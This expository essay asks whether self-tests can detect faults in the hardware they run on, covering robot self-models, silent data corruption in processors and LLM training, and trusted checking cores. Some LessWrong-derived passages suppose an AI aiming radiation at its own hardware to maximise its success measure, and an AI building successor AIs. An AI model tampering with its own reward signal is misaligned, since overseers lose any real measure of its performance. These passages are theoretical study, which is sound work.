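# Can a system test itself on the hardware it runs on? Physical self-models and the faults they share

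## The argument that a self-test shares the faults of its hardware

Many machines run self-tests, in which they compare their own behaviour or state with what it should be. The comparison needs a description of correct working. If the system stores that description and uses it to predict or check what it does, the description is a self-model. A self-model can be as small as one number, the answer a sound circuit should give, or as large as a simulation of a robot's whole body. *Self-Test and Diagnosis for Self-Aware Systems* (Kochte and Wunderlich, 2017), a survey of how chips check themselves, gives the example of a car's electronic control unit, which tests itself when the power comes on, repeats tests of its components while it runs, and logs failures for the workshop.

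A self-test is meant to find faults, which are physical defects, disturbances or design mistakes that can make a system compute wrongly. The self-test is itself a computation, and it runs in the same physical material, or substrate, as the rest of the system, such as the chips and memory of a computer or the brain tissue of an animal. A fault in the substrate can therefore disrupt the test as well as the part being tested. In the worst case, a fault prevents the test from detecting that same fault.

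### A robot that modelled its own body

In the mid-2000s Josh Bongard, Victor Zykov and Hod Lipson, then at Cornell University, worked with a four-legged robot that had eight motorised joints and no built-in plan of its own body. *Automated Synthesis of Body Schema using Multiple Sensor Modalities* (Bongard, Zykov and Lipson, 2006), an early account of the work, shows that a robot's self-model can be simple. When the researchers supplied everything except the lengths of the leg parts, the model was a list of eight numbers. When the program also had to work out which part joined which, the model was a table of eight rows and four columns. A simulator turned the numbers into a virtual body, put it in the same pose as the real robot, and scored it by how far its tilt, foot contacts and ground clearance differed from the real robot's readings. The program succeeded in one run out of ten when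 it also had to work out how the parts joined.

Later that year the three researchers tested whether the robot could recover from damage. The robot moved, and a program evolved fifteen candidate models of its body to explain the resulting tilt. The program then searched for the movement for which the models' predictions differed most, because its result would rule out the most candidates, and the robot performed it. After sixteen rounds, the most accurate model was used to plan a walk. Then the robot lost the lower part of one leg. The program resumed modelling from the last good model and produced one with a shortened leg. A new gait planned with that model kept the robot moving forward. Bongard told Scientific American that the main advance was building a model, because a planetary rover cannot recover by making hundreds of thousands of trial movements, during which it might fall off a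 cliff.

Even with no damage to its electronics, the robot had no direct way to tell whether its best model was right, because the program could compare models only with sensor readings, not with the body. The researchers therefore measured how much the candidate models disagreed with one another. Over thirty runs, this disagreement had a rank correlation of 0.425 with the real error, which made it a useful but far from conclusive sign of error.

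The models have become much richer since. Columbia Engineering's *Robots Learn How to Move By Watching Themselves* traces them from the stick figures of 2006, through models built with several cameras about a decade ago, to one that needs a single ordinary camera. Hu, Lin and Lipson (2023) described the single-camera model in *Teaching Robots to Build Simulations of Themselves*, which *Nature Machine Intelligence* published in February 2025. A robot arm moved through its range of poses in front of the camera, and three small neural networks, 333 kilobytes in all, learned from 10,000 images to predict which points in space the arm would occupy at given joint angles. When the researchers fitted a bent link, the predictions stopped matching the camera images, and retraining on new images restored the match. Chen and Tan (2026), in *Analytic Robot Self-Model*, recovered the positions of the joint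 axes explicitly, and their model predicted the tip position of a real six-jointed arm with a median error of 6.4 millimetres, compared with 11.7 for a calibrated version of the nominal model.

Self-modelling is appealing partly because hand-made models become inaccurate. *Learning High-Fidelity Robot Self-Model with Articulated 3D Gaussian Splatting* (2025) lists unexpected damage, joint malfunction and wear among the causes. A robot can also recover without a self-model, by searching directly for a way of moving that works, but self-modelling copes better with large changes. *Damage Adaptation in Seconds for Architected Materials* (2026) notes that such search methods often depend on the damaged robot still resembling the simulation of the intact one.

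The Cornell and Columbia experiments, though, damaged a limb and not the computer that ran the model. In a follow-up study with the quadruped, the self-modelling ran on a standard desktop PC away from the robot, a memory card carried data between the two, and the tilt readings were taken by hand (Bongard, 2009, *Accelerating Self-Modeling in Cooperative Robot Teams*). The bent part in Hu and colleagues' robot was printed plastic, and their processing ran on a small onboard computer and a desktop graphics card, both intact. The program could detect the bent arm because the arm took no part in the computing. The experiment did not test damage to the processor or to the memory that held those 333 kilobytes.

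### The premises

The argument that takes up this missing case needs five premises.

1. A self-test consists of a stored self-model and a process that reads it, takes a measurement and compares the two.
2. In any built system the stored model and the process are both physical states of the substrate.
3. Faults change physical states or, where the design is at fault, set them wrongly from the start.
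4. Nothing confines faults to the part under test; they can also strike the tester, the part that carries out the test.
5. One of the states into which a fault can put the tester is the state that counts as "no fault".

It follows that a fault can produce the verdict "no fault" in a system that has one. Such a result is a false pass.

This is a modest point by itself, and it applies to more than self-tests, since a technician's voltmeter is a physical object too. But with a separate instrument, a false pass ordinarily takes two faults, one in the machine and one in the meter. If each has a one in a thousand chance of occurring and they are independent, both will occur together once in a million. When the tester and the tested part share a memory chip or a power supply, a single fault can affect both, and the chance of a false pass can come close to one in a thousand. The argument therefore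 depends mainly on the sharing. The fourth premise is the one a designer can change, because separate circuits or a separate power supply keep some faults from affecting the tester.

A version of this argument comes from agent foundations, the theoretical study of what agents are and how they can reason about a world that contains them. Much of that work first appeared on the internet forum LessWrong. In a discussion there of whether the Singularity Institute, a research group concerned with safe AI, had a feasible plan, one commenter assumed the institute had a formally proven design for an AI with good goals. The commenter argued that such an AI would need not only a logical model of itself but also an accurate physical model of how its hardware implements its algorithms and goals. A flipped bit in memory might replace those goals with others, or the AI might discover that aiming radiation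 at some piece of hardware drove its measure of success to the maximum. The commenter thought reliable hardware was probably an easier engineering problem than reliable software, but called it foolish to run even a proven design on the commodity machines of the day.

That comment supplies the second and third premises but not the step that matters most here, which is that a physical self-model would also have to be stored in memory, where a flipped bit could corrupt it. Other LessWrong writers approached the problem through learning theory, in which some idealised reasoners cannot represent the hypothesis that their own computation runs on hardware that can be destroyed. The later essay series *Embedded Agency* focused on agents made of the same material as their world. Before that, Eliezer Yudkowsky's posts on "corrupted hardware" had raised a related worry about human judgement.

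Telling a system about its hardware can cure its ignorance, but the system still shares the hardware's faults. *Questioning Computationalism* considers a person whose mind is copied onto a computer without their being told. The copy will not realise that the computer's temperature matters to it, and the essay's answer is that you can just tell the copy. The copy then knows about overheating, but that knowledge is stored on the computer that may overheat.

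### Where a fault can strike

A self-test can go wrong in the stored model, the measurement, the comparison or the response, and errors in some of these are more likely to cause a false pass than errors in others.

Damage to the stored model mostly causes false alarms. If one of the eight leg lengths in the quadruped's model had changed by accident, the simulator would have predicted the wrong tilt and a healthy leg would have looked short. The same holds for chips. In the simplest arrangement that Kochte and Wunderlich describe, a circuit condenses its test responses into a short signature and compares it with an expected value. If that value is a 32-bit number and a fault scrambles it at random, the chance that it matches the signature of a faulty circuit is one in 2<sup>32</sup>, or about one in 4.3 billion. A false pass needs a more systematic cause, such as continual updating. Once a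 program has refitted its self-model to a damaged body, the model predicts how the damaged body behaves, and the comparison shows no fault. Refitting helps a damaged robot keep walking, but it also stops the test from detecting the damage.

Measurement faults can go undetected in a similar way. In Bongard's follow-up study, each self-model included two extra numbers to correct for a steady bias in the tilt readings, whether it came from the motors, the sensors or sloping ground. If a failing sensor reads two degrees too high, the program can set the corresponding number to two and reproduce every reading, but the fit doesn't show whether the cause is a bad sensor or a gentle slope. Camera images can be faulty too. Hu and colleagues trained their method on clean silhouettes against a plain background, so *Robust Visual Embodiment* (2025) tested it with noise and clutter and added a stage to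 clean up the images. Chen and Tan point out that a good fit to images does not by itself show that the model has the joints right.

A fault in the comparison step can easily produce a false pass. However elaborate the test, it ends in something like a yes or a no, so a wire stuck at "match" would pass everything. If a fault had made the quadruped's scoring routine always return zero, every candidate body would have received a perfect score. Many chips contain extra circuitry that predicts the main logic's output and raises a signal when the two differ. Kochte and Wunderlich recommend adding periodic self-tests, because faults can build up in both the checking circuitry and the logic it checks.

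The system may also fail to respond to a fault that the test has detected. After a chip detects a fault, additional hardware and software must recalibrate it, switch off the bad module or move the work elsewhere. In *Elements of the Self-Healing System Problem Space*, a workshop talk on programs that repair themselves, Koopman (2003) asked researchers in that field whether they were assuming that the software managing the repair was perfect. He also asked how complete a system's self-model is, and how designers should deal with not knowing how much the system doesn't know. A failed response is not a false pass, since the test's verdict was right, but anyone who relies on the machine will have trouble telling the two apart.

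### Transient, permanent and design faults

Which remedies can work depends on how long a fault lasts and where it came from. Kochte and Wunderlich use "defect" for wrong or missing material in a circuit and "fault" for the engineer's abstract description of its effect. They point out that some errors, such as a bit flipped by a passing event, have no defect behind them. "Fault" also has a broader sense that covers all of these.

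A transient fault is a brief disturbance, and Koopman thinks most faults are of this kind. If one disrupts a comparison, rerunning the test will usually give the right result. But if it flips a bit in the stored self-model, every rerun will read the same wrong bit until something rewrites it.

A permanent fault is a lasting physical defect, such as a broken connection or a worn transistor. Repeating a test does little good when the tester does its arithmetic on the defective unit. Some permanent faults cause errors only at certain temperatures or in certain states of the system. Kochte and Wunderlich describe failures in the field that a laboratory cannot reproduce, so the part is recorded as "no trouble found".

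A design fault is present in every copy of the hardware, so replacing one copy with another will not remove it. The fault can also get into the self-model by accident. Suppose an engineer obtains the expected answer by running a new, undamaged chip of the same design and recording its output. If the design makes the chip multiply wrongly, the recorded answer will be wrong in the same way, and every chip from the factory will match it.

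### How much follows

People who accept the premises can still draw conclusions of quite different strength from them.

The five premises establish only the weak conclusion that a self-test can be wrong, meaning that the probability of a pass, given a fault, is greater than zero. Engineers could reach this conclusion without the premises, since few tests detect every fault even when they work properly. A test's coverage is the share of faults it detects when the tester itself works, so a test with 95 per cent coverage misses one fault in twenty even then. The premises add that full coverage would not reduce the misses to zero.

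The middle conclusion is that a self-test is more likely to be wrong when there is a fault to find. Suppose, for example, that a tester malfunctions in one run out of a thousand on sound machines. If it shares nothing with the part it tests, the rate stays the same when that part is faulty. Now suppose the two share a power supply that causes a tenth of the tested part's faults and disrupts the tester each time. On faulty machines, the tester then malfunctions in at least one run out of ten. An engineer who had measured its reliability on sound machines would underestimate the malfunction rate by a factor of at least a hundred on the faulty machines the test is meant to detect. The premises do not establish that real machines are like this. Establishing that would require measuring how often one fault disables both parts, and how often the disabled tester reports "pass" rather than "fail"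 or nothing.

The strong conclusion is that a passed self-test is no evidence at all. In terms of probability, this would require a faulty system to pass as often as a sound one. The invented machine is far from meeting that condition, because nine tenths of its faults don't affect the power supply, and the test works as well as ever for those. To reach the strong conclusion by counting faults, one would have to show that almost every fault also corrupts the tester in a way that makes it report a pass. One could instead argue that a system's grounds for trusting its tester have come through that same tester. That argument is about what can count as evidence, so no failure rate, however low, would answer it.

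## The view that a self-test cannot be separated from its hardware

The most sceptical view of self-testing starts from the claim that software is a state of the hardware on which it runs. Bennett, Welsh and Ciaunica (2024), in *Why is anything conscious?*, use the term "computational dualism" for the opposing view that a program and its machine are two separate things, because it resembles Descartes's division of mind from body. On that opposing view, a sound program could inspect an unsound machine. The paper is about consciousness, but its objection applies to any computer. A Python program depends on an interpreter written in C, which depends on machine code, which depends on circuits. Each layer is a simplified description of part of what the layer below it does. A testing program is also such a description, and if the circuits stop matching it, the circuits still determine what the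 machine does.

Suppose an engineer distrusts a processor's multiplier. She writes a program that multiplies 7 by 8, compares the result with 56 and prints "pass" if they match. To run it, the processor has to load the numbers, multiply, compare, and then branch to one instruction or another. She can write a second program to test the comparing circuit, but that program also ends in a comparison and a branch. Rewriting the test in another language, or running it in a virtual machine (a program that imitates a whole computer), still uses the same circuits. Whatever the order of her tests, the first one relies on circuits that no test has yet checked. On this view, a self-test always depends on some hardware it hasn't checked, and a fault there can determine the result.

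This would matter little if broken processors always stopped, because a stopped machine reports nothing. Most system software assumes that they do, according to *Cores that don't count* (Hochschild, Turner and colleagues, 2021), a paper from Google. But Google had found cores, the independent processing units on a chip, that passed the manufacturer's tests, kept running and sometimes computed wrongly. The paper calls them "mercurial". Because a defect may sit in one component of a core, a small change in a program can make the core much more or less reliable. Often the only symptom is the wrong result, with no error signal. Engineers call this silent data corruption.

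### An encryption error that undid itself

One of Google's mercurial cores made the same mistake every time it ran AES, the standard method of scrambling data with a secret key. The core could encrypt data and then decrypt it to recover the original, but when another machine decrypted what the core had encrypted, the result was gibberish.

A programmer might well test encryption by such a round trip, since it needs no stored answers and works on any data. To see why it fails here, let *E* be correct encryption with a given key and *D* correct decryption, so that *D*(*E*(*x*)) = *x* for every block of data *x*. The faulty core computes some other function *F* in place of *E*, and some function *G* in place of *D*. The test checks whether

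*G*(*F*(*x*)) = *x*.

If *F* never turns two different blocks into the same output, it has an inverse. If *G* is that inverse, the equation holds for every *x*. The equation doesn't involve the correct function *E*, so the test can show only that the core's two operations undo each other. A healthy machine computes *D*(*F*(*x*)), which equals *x* only for blocks on which *F* and *E* agree.

A toy cipher shows one way this could happen. Suppose encryption adds a key to a number, decryption subtracts it, and the key is 5. The number 20 should encrypt to 25. A core that always misreads the key as 6 produces 26, then subtracts 6 and recovers 20. A machine without this fault subtracts 5 from 26 and gets 21. In AES, a single wrong bit in the key scrambles the whole block, so the second machine would get nonsense rather than a number that is off by one.

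More testing doesn't help, because the programmer could try a billion random blocks and every one would pass. If the fault had affected only encryption, *G* would have been the correct *D*, and the first block would almost certainly have exposed the fault. But when a fault affects encryption and decryption in matching ways, the round trip passes every time. This core therefore supports the sceptical view as well as any known defective core does.

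### How common defective processors are

*Cores that don't count* gives only a rough rate of a few mercurial cores per several thousand machines. Earlier in 2021, after running a large library of tests across its data centres, Meta had reported hundreds of defective processors among hundreds of thousands of machines. In the case Meta described at length, a machine sometimes calculated a file's size as zero, which caused a database to lose files. The engineers traced the problem to one core, which gave 0 instead of 156 as the whole-number part of 1.1 to the power 53. The same core correctly gave 142 for 1.1 to the power 52.

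*Understanding Silent Data Corruptions in a Large Production CPU Population* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gives more exact figures, from tests of over a million Alibaba Cloud processors in 28 data centres over 32 months. The 633 test programs came from the chip manufacturer, and most exercise one feature of a processor, such as floating-point arithmetic or the cache. Each processor ran the tests on arrival from the factory, on delivery to the data centre and before entering service. Regular rounds of testing followed, each of which took months to cover the whole fleet.

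The tests found 3.61 defective processors in every 10,000, and the manufacturer confirmed every one. Tests before service found 3.262 of these, and the regular rounds found the other 0.348. The processors caught in the regular rounds had passed every test before entering service, and some had also passed several regular rounds. Defect rates for different processor designs ranged from 0.082 to 9.29 per 10,000, and newer designs did no better than older ones. *Silent Data Corruption by 10x Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing* (2025) argues that manufacturers' tests miss about ten times as many defective chips as the industry's targets allow.

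In about half of Alibaba's defective processors, only one core was faulty. In the others, the defect affected every core, though some cores erred far less often than others under the same test. Moving a test to another core on the same chip therefore helps in some cases, but moving it to another program on the same core still runs it on the defective hardware.

### Faults that a test does not trigger

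Some defective processors passed earlier rounds of testing, which shows how much a test result can depend on the conditions of the test. Wang and colleagues repeatedly ran the failed tests on 27 processors. Some combinations of processor and test program produced hundreds of errors a minute, while others produced one error in a hundred minutes. In 51.2 per cent of the combinations, errors occurred more than once a minute.

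The length of a useful test depends heavily on these rates. If errors arrive at random, a three-minute test has a 95 per cent chance of catching a defect that causes an error once a minute. For a defect that causes one every hundred minutes, the test must run for about five hours to have the same chance. Since nobody knows beforehand which of the 633 programs will expose the defect, each would have to run for five hours. Running them one after another would occupy a processor for more than four months.

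Whether a test detects a defect can also depend on the processor's temperature. One processor failed a certain test only above 59 °C, a normal working temperature but well above its idle temperature of about 45 °C. Several days of testing at lower temperatures produced no errors. Another processor failed a test only when a more demanding program had run just before it and warmed the chip. In another case, an update to the test software made the same tests run more efficiently and generate less heat, so a defective processor produced errors less often. An operator who looked only at the results might have thought that the processor had improved.

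In such cases, running the test changes the condition of the hardware being tested, because the tester and the hardware it tests draw power and give off heat in the same piece of silicon. This supports the sceptical view in a way that the encryption error does not. Even if the comparison works perfectly and the stored answer is right, the test can miss a fault because running it did not create the conditions in which the fault appears.

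Operators have tried to get round this by testing while the machine does its ordinary work. Meta's *Silent errors* (2022) compares two programmes that the company had run for more than three years. Fleetscanner tests machines while they are out of service, and ripple runs short tests alongside live workloads. The Cyber Post reported that ripple found 70 per cent of the corruptions in the fleet within 15 days. Fleetscanner took six months to find the same ones, but it also found others, and Meta recommended using both. Meta (2025) described running artificial workloads before machines enter service, to make elusive faults more repeatable.

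### Corruption in large training runs

Much of the newest work is about training large language models, which uses thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. Training adjusts a model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to reduce a measure of error called the loss. Google estimated that silent corruption affected the training of its Gemini models every week or two. Meta attributed six unplanned interruptions during 54 days of Llama 3 training to silent corruption.

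Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, obtained fifteen defective nodes, each a server with several such chips, from a cloud company that had withdrawn them from service. They paired each one with a healthy node and trained identical models on both, using software that fixed the order of every operation. Healthy nodes all gave exactly the same results, so any difference within a pair came from the defective node. The researchers always ran the comparison on the healthy node to keep the defect from affecting it. This precaution is in line with the sceptical view, although they still had to assume that the link between the two nodes carried the numbers correctly.

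Engineers usually monitor a training run by watching the loss. This is a kind of self-test, since the system measures its own performance and a sudden jump suggests trouble. The test worked poorly on the defective nodes. When the researchers trained models from scratch, the loss curves were almost identical to those on the healthy node, even though the weights drifted steadily away from the correct ones. One node disturbed the calculations throughout without visibly affecting the loss. When the researchers later fine-tuned an existing model on sets of questions, some nodes did produce spikes in the loss. On one node, a spike came near the end of a run, and the finished model got every question in that set wrong.

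Weights can drift without making a model worse. Most of the further-trained models did about as well as those from the healthy node, and their answers differed from those models' answers no more than if the training data had been shuffled differently. But the researchers could not use the loss to tell the harmless cases from the one that was about to fail.

The experiment also ran into the problem that Alibaba had with heat. To find where errors entered, Ma and colleagues first compared the two nodes after every block of the model's calculations. Pausing for these comparisons left the chips idle for more of the time, and three of the fifteen nodes showed no errors. With only one comparison per training step, all fifteen showed errors, and one node that had seldom erred under the more frequent checks produced a mismatch at every step. The researchers concluded that frequent checking lowers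 the load on the chips and therefore the rate of errors.

Other groups report that standard tests do badly on such hardware. *SDCs in the Wild*, a 2026 paper from the technology company ByteDance, examines 23 defective graphics processors from a production cluster. In ByteDance's experience, the usual tests miss over 60 per cent of defective devices. These tests are microbenchmarks, small artificial programs that exercise one operation at a time. Whether an error appears depends heavily on the data and on which unit of the chip handles it, so a defective device can pass a general stress test. Many of the defects also appeared only as the chips aged, so a pass is informative only for a limited time. *LLM-PRISM* (2026) studies permanent faults in graphics processors that cause errors only under certain operating conditions. An operator could easily mistake these faults for temporary disturbances.

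The size of an error doesn't reliably indicate how much it matters, either. *TrainSDC* (2026) reports that some large errors fade as training continues, while others bias later updates and leave lasting damage. A check that reacts only to large deviations will raise some needless alarms and miss some harmful errors. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao, 2026) describes a method that instead detects signatures of harmful updates and repeats the latest training step when it finds one. The method worked well on models of up to 1.3 billion parameters, but repeating a step on the same chip helps only if the chip doesn't produce the same error again.

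### What tests on the same hardware catch

A self-test can find faults in the hardware it runs on. Ma and colleagues could study fifteen defective nodes because tests had already caught them. As one of its checks, the cloud company ran a short training job on the node itself and compared the results with values computed in advance. At Alibaba, tests that processors ran on themselves before entering service found nine-tenths of the defective processors the company identified.

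The sceptical argument wrongly infers that a test must share a fault because it shares the hardware. Software may well be a state of the hardware, but a defect may affect only a few of a modern chip's billions of transistors. Google's core made its mistake in encryption, and nothing suggests that it was unable to compare two numbers. The AES standard includes worked examples with their correct outputs. If the core had encrypted one of these examples and compared its result with the published output, the two would almost certainly have differed, and the test would have detected the fault.

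A defender of the view can correctly reply that the published answer came from outside the core. If the engineer had obtained it by running the faulty core, the test would have passed. But an AES block is 16 bytes long, so the test needs only 16 bytes from outside, computed correctly once, and the core can do everything else.

The first test in any sequence still relies on unchecked circuits for its comparison and its branch. Wang and colleagues found defects in five features, including vector operations, floating-point arithmetic and the cache. They offer two possible explanations. These features may be more fragile than others, or other features may fail just as often but be used so heavily by operating systems that a fault there crashes the machine. Every program constantly compares and branches, so if the second explanation is right, the circuits a self-test depends on are also the least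 likely to fail unnoticed.

Some defects give themselves away because they are inconsistent. *ITHICA* (2026) proposes checking instructions within the same thread, meaning the same running sequence of instructions, to deal with silent corruption caused by defects. The simplest way to check a core against itself is to repeat a calculation. Suppose that a core gets a calculation wrong with probability *p*, independently on each run, and that the wrong answer is always the same. A program runs the calculation twice and compares. The two results differ with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), and both are wrong with probability *p*². Among the pairs that contain an error, the share that the check misses is therefore

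*p*² / (*p*² + 2*p*(1 − *p*)) = *p* / (2 − *p*).

If a core errs once in a hundred runs, the check misses about one in 200 of the pairs of runs that contain an error. If the core errs every time, as Google's did with AES, the check misses them all. It would catch more errors if the core's wrong answers varied, since two wrong results would often differ. It might miss more if the core ran hot through both runs, because the errors would no longer be independent.

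Repetition and stored answers thus have different weaknesses, and a tester can use both on the same core.

| Behaviour of the defect | Running twice and comparing | Comparing with a stored answer |
|---|---|---|
| Same mistake every time, on nearly all inputs | Misses it | Catches it at once |
| Occasional mistakes on ordinary inputs | Catches most errors as they occur | Catches it if the test runs long enough |
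| Same mistake every time, on a few inputs | Misses it | Catches it only if the test includes one of those inputs |
| Mistakes only when the chip is hot or busy | Catches some, during heavy work | Catches it only if the test heats or loads the chip enough |

Meta's faulty core got one power of 1.1 wrong and the power before it right, which shows how hard it can be to find a defect limited to certain inputs. Nobody can store the answers to every calculation. Checking whether a result looks plausible does little to catch many arithmetic defects, because the errors are often tiny. At Alibaba, 99.9 per cent of the wrong double-precision results were off by less than 0.02 per cent. Ma and colleagues added checksums to the large multiplications in their training runs, but these also failed to detect corruption reliably. They recommend repeating part of the work on a spare set of chips. For heat-triggered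 defects, Wang and colleagues propose limiting the processor's temperature in service, since long hot tests of every processor would be inefficient and could damage the chips.

Defective processors fail self-tests more often than sound ones do, which rules out the strong conclusion that a pass is no evidence of soundness. Alibaba's figure of nine-tenths overestimates how many defects its early tests catch, because the total leaves out defects that no test has found. But passing even a test that misses 60 per cent of defective devices is some evidence of soundness, provided that sound devices nearly always pass.

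The middle conclusion, that a tester is more likely to malfunction on a faulty machine, holds for some real hardware. A sound core decrypts correctly, but Google's faulty core decrypted wrongly in exactly the way that hid its other error. At Alibaba, a storage application kept reporting damaged data, and weeks of debugging showed that these were false alarms, caused by a processor that miscalculated the checksums used to verify the data. It is harder to say how often a fault makes the tester pass a defective machine. Many of the missed defects escaped because the test, though it worked as designed, never supplied the heat, load or input that would have exposed them. Alibaba's figures do not separate those misses from the ones in which the defect affected the tester.

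## The view that a small trusted part can do the checking

The sceptical view is right that the first test in any sequence relies on circuits that no test has checked. Engineers have long handled this in practice by choosing those circuits in advance, keeping them few and simple, protecting them well, and having them test everything else. These circuits are the system's trusted core, the part that is assumed to be correct when it tests the rest.

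A simple version needs no special hardware. NASA's *Computer Self-Test* describes a procedure for spacecraft computers in which the program first tests the most elementary instructions. These use only a small fraction of the circuits, which serve as the trusted core. The program then uses these instructions to build a short routine that gives a yes-or-no result. The routine checks the remaining instructions, from the simplest to the most complex, and other tests cover the memory and the input and output. A spacecraft computer typically runs such a program every second or two.

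### The STAR computer

The Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) in California gave the trusted core its own hardware in the experimental STAR (Self-Testing And Repairing) computer, which began operating in 1969. JPL wanted a machine that could run an unmanned spacecraft for ten years or more on a trip to the outer planets. Controllers on the ground would be little help in an emergency because, according to Time's *A Star Is Born*, news of a fault near Neptune would take four hours to reach them.

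*The STAR (Self-Testing And Repairing) Computer* (Avizienis, Gilley and colleagues, 1971) describes a machine with separate units for arithmetic, logic, memory and other functions, and unpowered spares for each. A test-and-repair processor, or TARP, monitors them all.

The TARP checked every word that passed between units, using a code based on division by 15. A number filled 28 bits of a 32-bit word, and the other four bits held a check value, which was 15 minus the number's remainder on division by 15. For the number 100, the remainder is 10, so the check value is 5. The arrangement of the bits made every correct word a multiple of 15. Flipping a single bit changes a word by a power of two, which is never a multiple of 15, so the check caught all such errors. A word scrambled at random would still pass about one time in fifteen.

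Arithmetic preserves the code, so the TARP could check a sum without redoing it. Logical operations destroy the code, so for those JPL ran two copies of the logic unit and compared their outputs. The designers also planned for a dead unit, which sends only zeros. A correctly coded zero has a check value of 15, so a word of all zeros counted as an error.

Some faults produce a valid word at the wrong moment, so each unit sent short status messages, such as "write complete", and the TARP compared them with the messages it predicted from the current instruction. Those predictions amounted to a small self-model. When something didn't match, the TARP stopped the machine, reset it and restarted the program from a saved point, which cleared most transient faults. If the same unit failed again, the TARP cut its power and switched on a spare.

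JPL's engineers called the TARP the "hard core" of the machine. They kept three copies running and two spares, and a command took effect only if at least two copies voted for it. If one copy disagreed with the other two, the machine tried to reset it to match them, and replaced it if that failed. Since the design needed three working copies at all times, the engineers concentrated on making the TARP as simple as possible.

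Voting helps a great deal when the copies fail independently. If each copy votes wrongly with probability *p*, the probability that at least two of the three do so is

3*p*² − 2*p*³.

For a *p* of one in a thousand, that comes to about three in a million. But something has to count the votes, and in STAR this was the magnetic power switch in each unit, whose control windings responded only when enough copies sent a signal. If such a switch failed once in 100,000 times, the chance of a wrong action would rise from about three in a million to about thirteen, mostly because of the switch. A fourth or fifth voting copy would hardly change that chance.

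Avizienis and colleagues added redundant components to the switches and buses (the shared wires between units) to protect them from short circuits. They still listed making these parts immune to faults as an open research problem. Voting and spares also do not protect against a design fault, because every copy shares it.

The value of the spares also depended on this core. In idealised models, unpowered spares made a computer last at least ten times as long on average, while voting among three copies of everything typically made it last less than twice as long. But the spares gave this gain only if the machine detected failures and replaced units successfully. If it succeeds nine times out of ten, it will get through only ten units on average before a failure it cannot handle, even with unlimited spares.

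### A core on ordinary processors

STAR's core was a separate processor, but in most computers the checking software runs on the same processors as everything else. In *The Reliable Computing Base*, Engel and Döbel (2012) gave that name to the hardware and software that must keep working for software-based fault tolerance to be effective. They adapted the term from "trusted computing base" in computer security.

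In the same year, Döbel and Härtig's *Who Watches the Watchmen?* looked for a way to protect such a base. Their experimental operating system ran two or three copies of a program on separate cores and compared the copies whenever they called on the operating system. This can catch a bit that cosmic radiation has flipped in one copy, but it cannot protect the software that manages the copies, because that software does the comparing. The paper therefore proposed a chip with a few specially hardened cores for the base and many cheap ones for everything else. An earlier design called DIVA had also put sturdier "checker cores", built from larger components, on the same chip as the main processor, but no general-purpose hardware used it.

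The two researchers had no chip with hardened cores, so they measured only how much their scheme slowed programs down, on an ordinary machine with twelve processors. They also examined the faults that could still get past it. In one, an unhardened core writes to the wrong place in memory and overwrites another copy or the manager's data. To prevent this, the memory management unit, which limits the memory a program can reach, must work on every unhardened core. The trusted part therefore includes hardware that the designers had chosen not to trust, unless they add another barrier around the memory.

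### A core that has to work only once

STAR's core had to work for the whole mission. *Imagine a world where minds run on physics*, a post from LessWrong's agent-foundations discussions, leads to a version of the view in which the core needs to work only briefly.

*Imagine a world where minds run on physics* is set in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that turn on and off by fixed rules and can form a working computer. The post describes a computer that holds a description of its whole world, including itself, and can build things by firing moving patterns of cells at one another. The computer searches for an output that it can prove would achieve its goal, such as filling the world with as many copies as possible of some stable pattern, then produces that output and stops. According to the post, such a machine would never drift from its goal, even if it took itself apart for materials, as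 long as its model of the world was accurate.

A commenter named Nesov objected that this was true only because the problem ruled out interference. The machine's proofs concern an undisturbed calculation, so if something altered the computer halfway through, the proofs would no longer describe its output. The author replied that any AI needs some undisturbed calculation at the start, since it has little chance if someone bombs it while its software is still loading. But its one action could be to build a second AI with the same goal and better protection, so the designer would have to protect the original hardware only until then.

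Nesov accepted that one could think of an AI as a device that makes a single decision about which program to run next, but he raised two difficulties. First, the setup in the post did not guarantee protection, so the program was vulnerable throughout its calculation and not just while it loaded. Second, a slightly flawed AI might build a slightly flawed successor, which would make a small mistake of its own, and so on until, by the trillionth step, the errors had destroyed the world.

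How serious the second difficulty is depends on whether the errors shrink. Suppose that each AI has a probability *ε* of building a harmful successor. The chance that *n* successions all go well is

(1 − *ε*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

With *ε* at one in a million, this falls to a half after about 693,000 successions. If better shielding halved the risk at each succession, the total risk would stay below two in a million, however long the chain. That is the most favourable reading of the author's reply. But shielding reduces only errors from disturbed hardware. Nesov also worried about design errors, and an AI that is slightly worse at designing successors may pass on a larger risk than it inherited.

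The author agreed with these points and admitted not knowing how to approach the harder problem. The author thought that a proof checker in the first AI would solve the problem if people knew the laws of physics perfectly, because a theorem doesn't wear out, however many successors rely on it. If they didn't, some undiscovered law might do just the kind of damage that the AI had failed to guard against. Someone replied that even the first claim was wrong, because an AI might fill the future with machinery that works on its problem forever and never acts.

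The proof checker stops one kind of error from accumulating, since a valid proof about the trillionth machine is as good as one about the first. But the checker runs on a computer, and a flipped bit during the first check could make it accept an invalid proof. In STAR, the other copies could outvote a faulty TARP and the machine could reset it, but an AI that acts once and hands over control has no second chance to find such a mistake.

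### Proof checkers verified down to machine code

A proof checker is a natural choice for a trusted core. It accepts a proof only if every step follows from the axioms and earlier steps, so it can be far simpler than the program that found the proof. *Metamath Zero* (Carneiro, 2019) describes a checker designed so that its own correctness can be proved. Carneiro notes that calling such a part "trusted", in the sense that an error there would matter, may be misleading, since nobody need trust it.

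Metamath Zero keeps the difficult work outside the checker. A large program that is not guaranteed to be correct helps the user find a proof and writes every step to a file. A second file, short enough for a person to read, lists the axioms and the theorems. The checker reports success only if the first file proves those theorems from those axioms. Carneiro treats the proof file as if it came from an attacker, so nothing in it should be able to make the checker malfunction.

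Carneiro (2019) acknowledges in *Specifying verified x86 software from scratch* that if a checker is used to prove its own correctness, a bug might allow it to prove that it has no bugs. The best remedy he sees is to make the trusted part small enough for a person to inspect. In his 2022 thesis, *Metamath Zero*, he compares a checker's proof of its own correctness to a suspect's claim to be telling the truth. But that proof and a person's reading of the code are more convincing together than either is alone, because people and computers make different kinds of mistakes.

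According to Carneiro, a proof of correctness could stop at any of five levels: a logical version of the program, its actual code, the machine code that the processor runs, the chip's logic gates, or the process by which a factory makes the chip. He saw no theoretical reason to stop before the last level. But a proof about one chip design would be useless to anyone with a different chip, and most manufacturers keep their designs secret. He therefore stopped at machine code for the x86-64 family of processors, which many people own. His model of these processors covers only the roughly 25 instructions that a simple checker needs.

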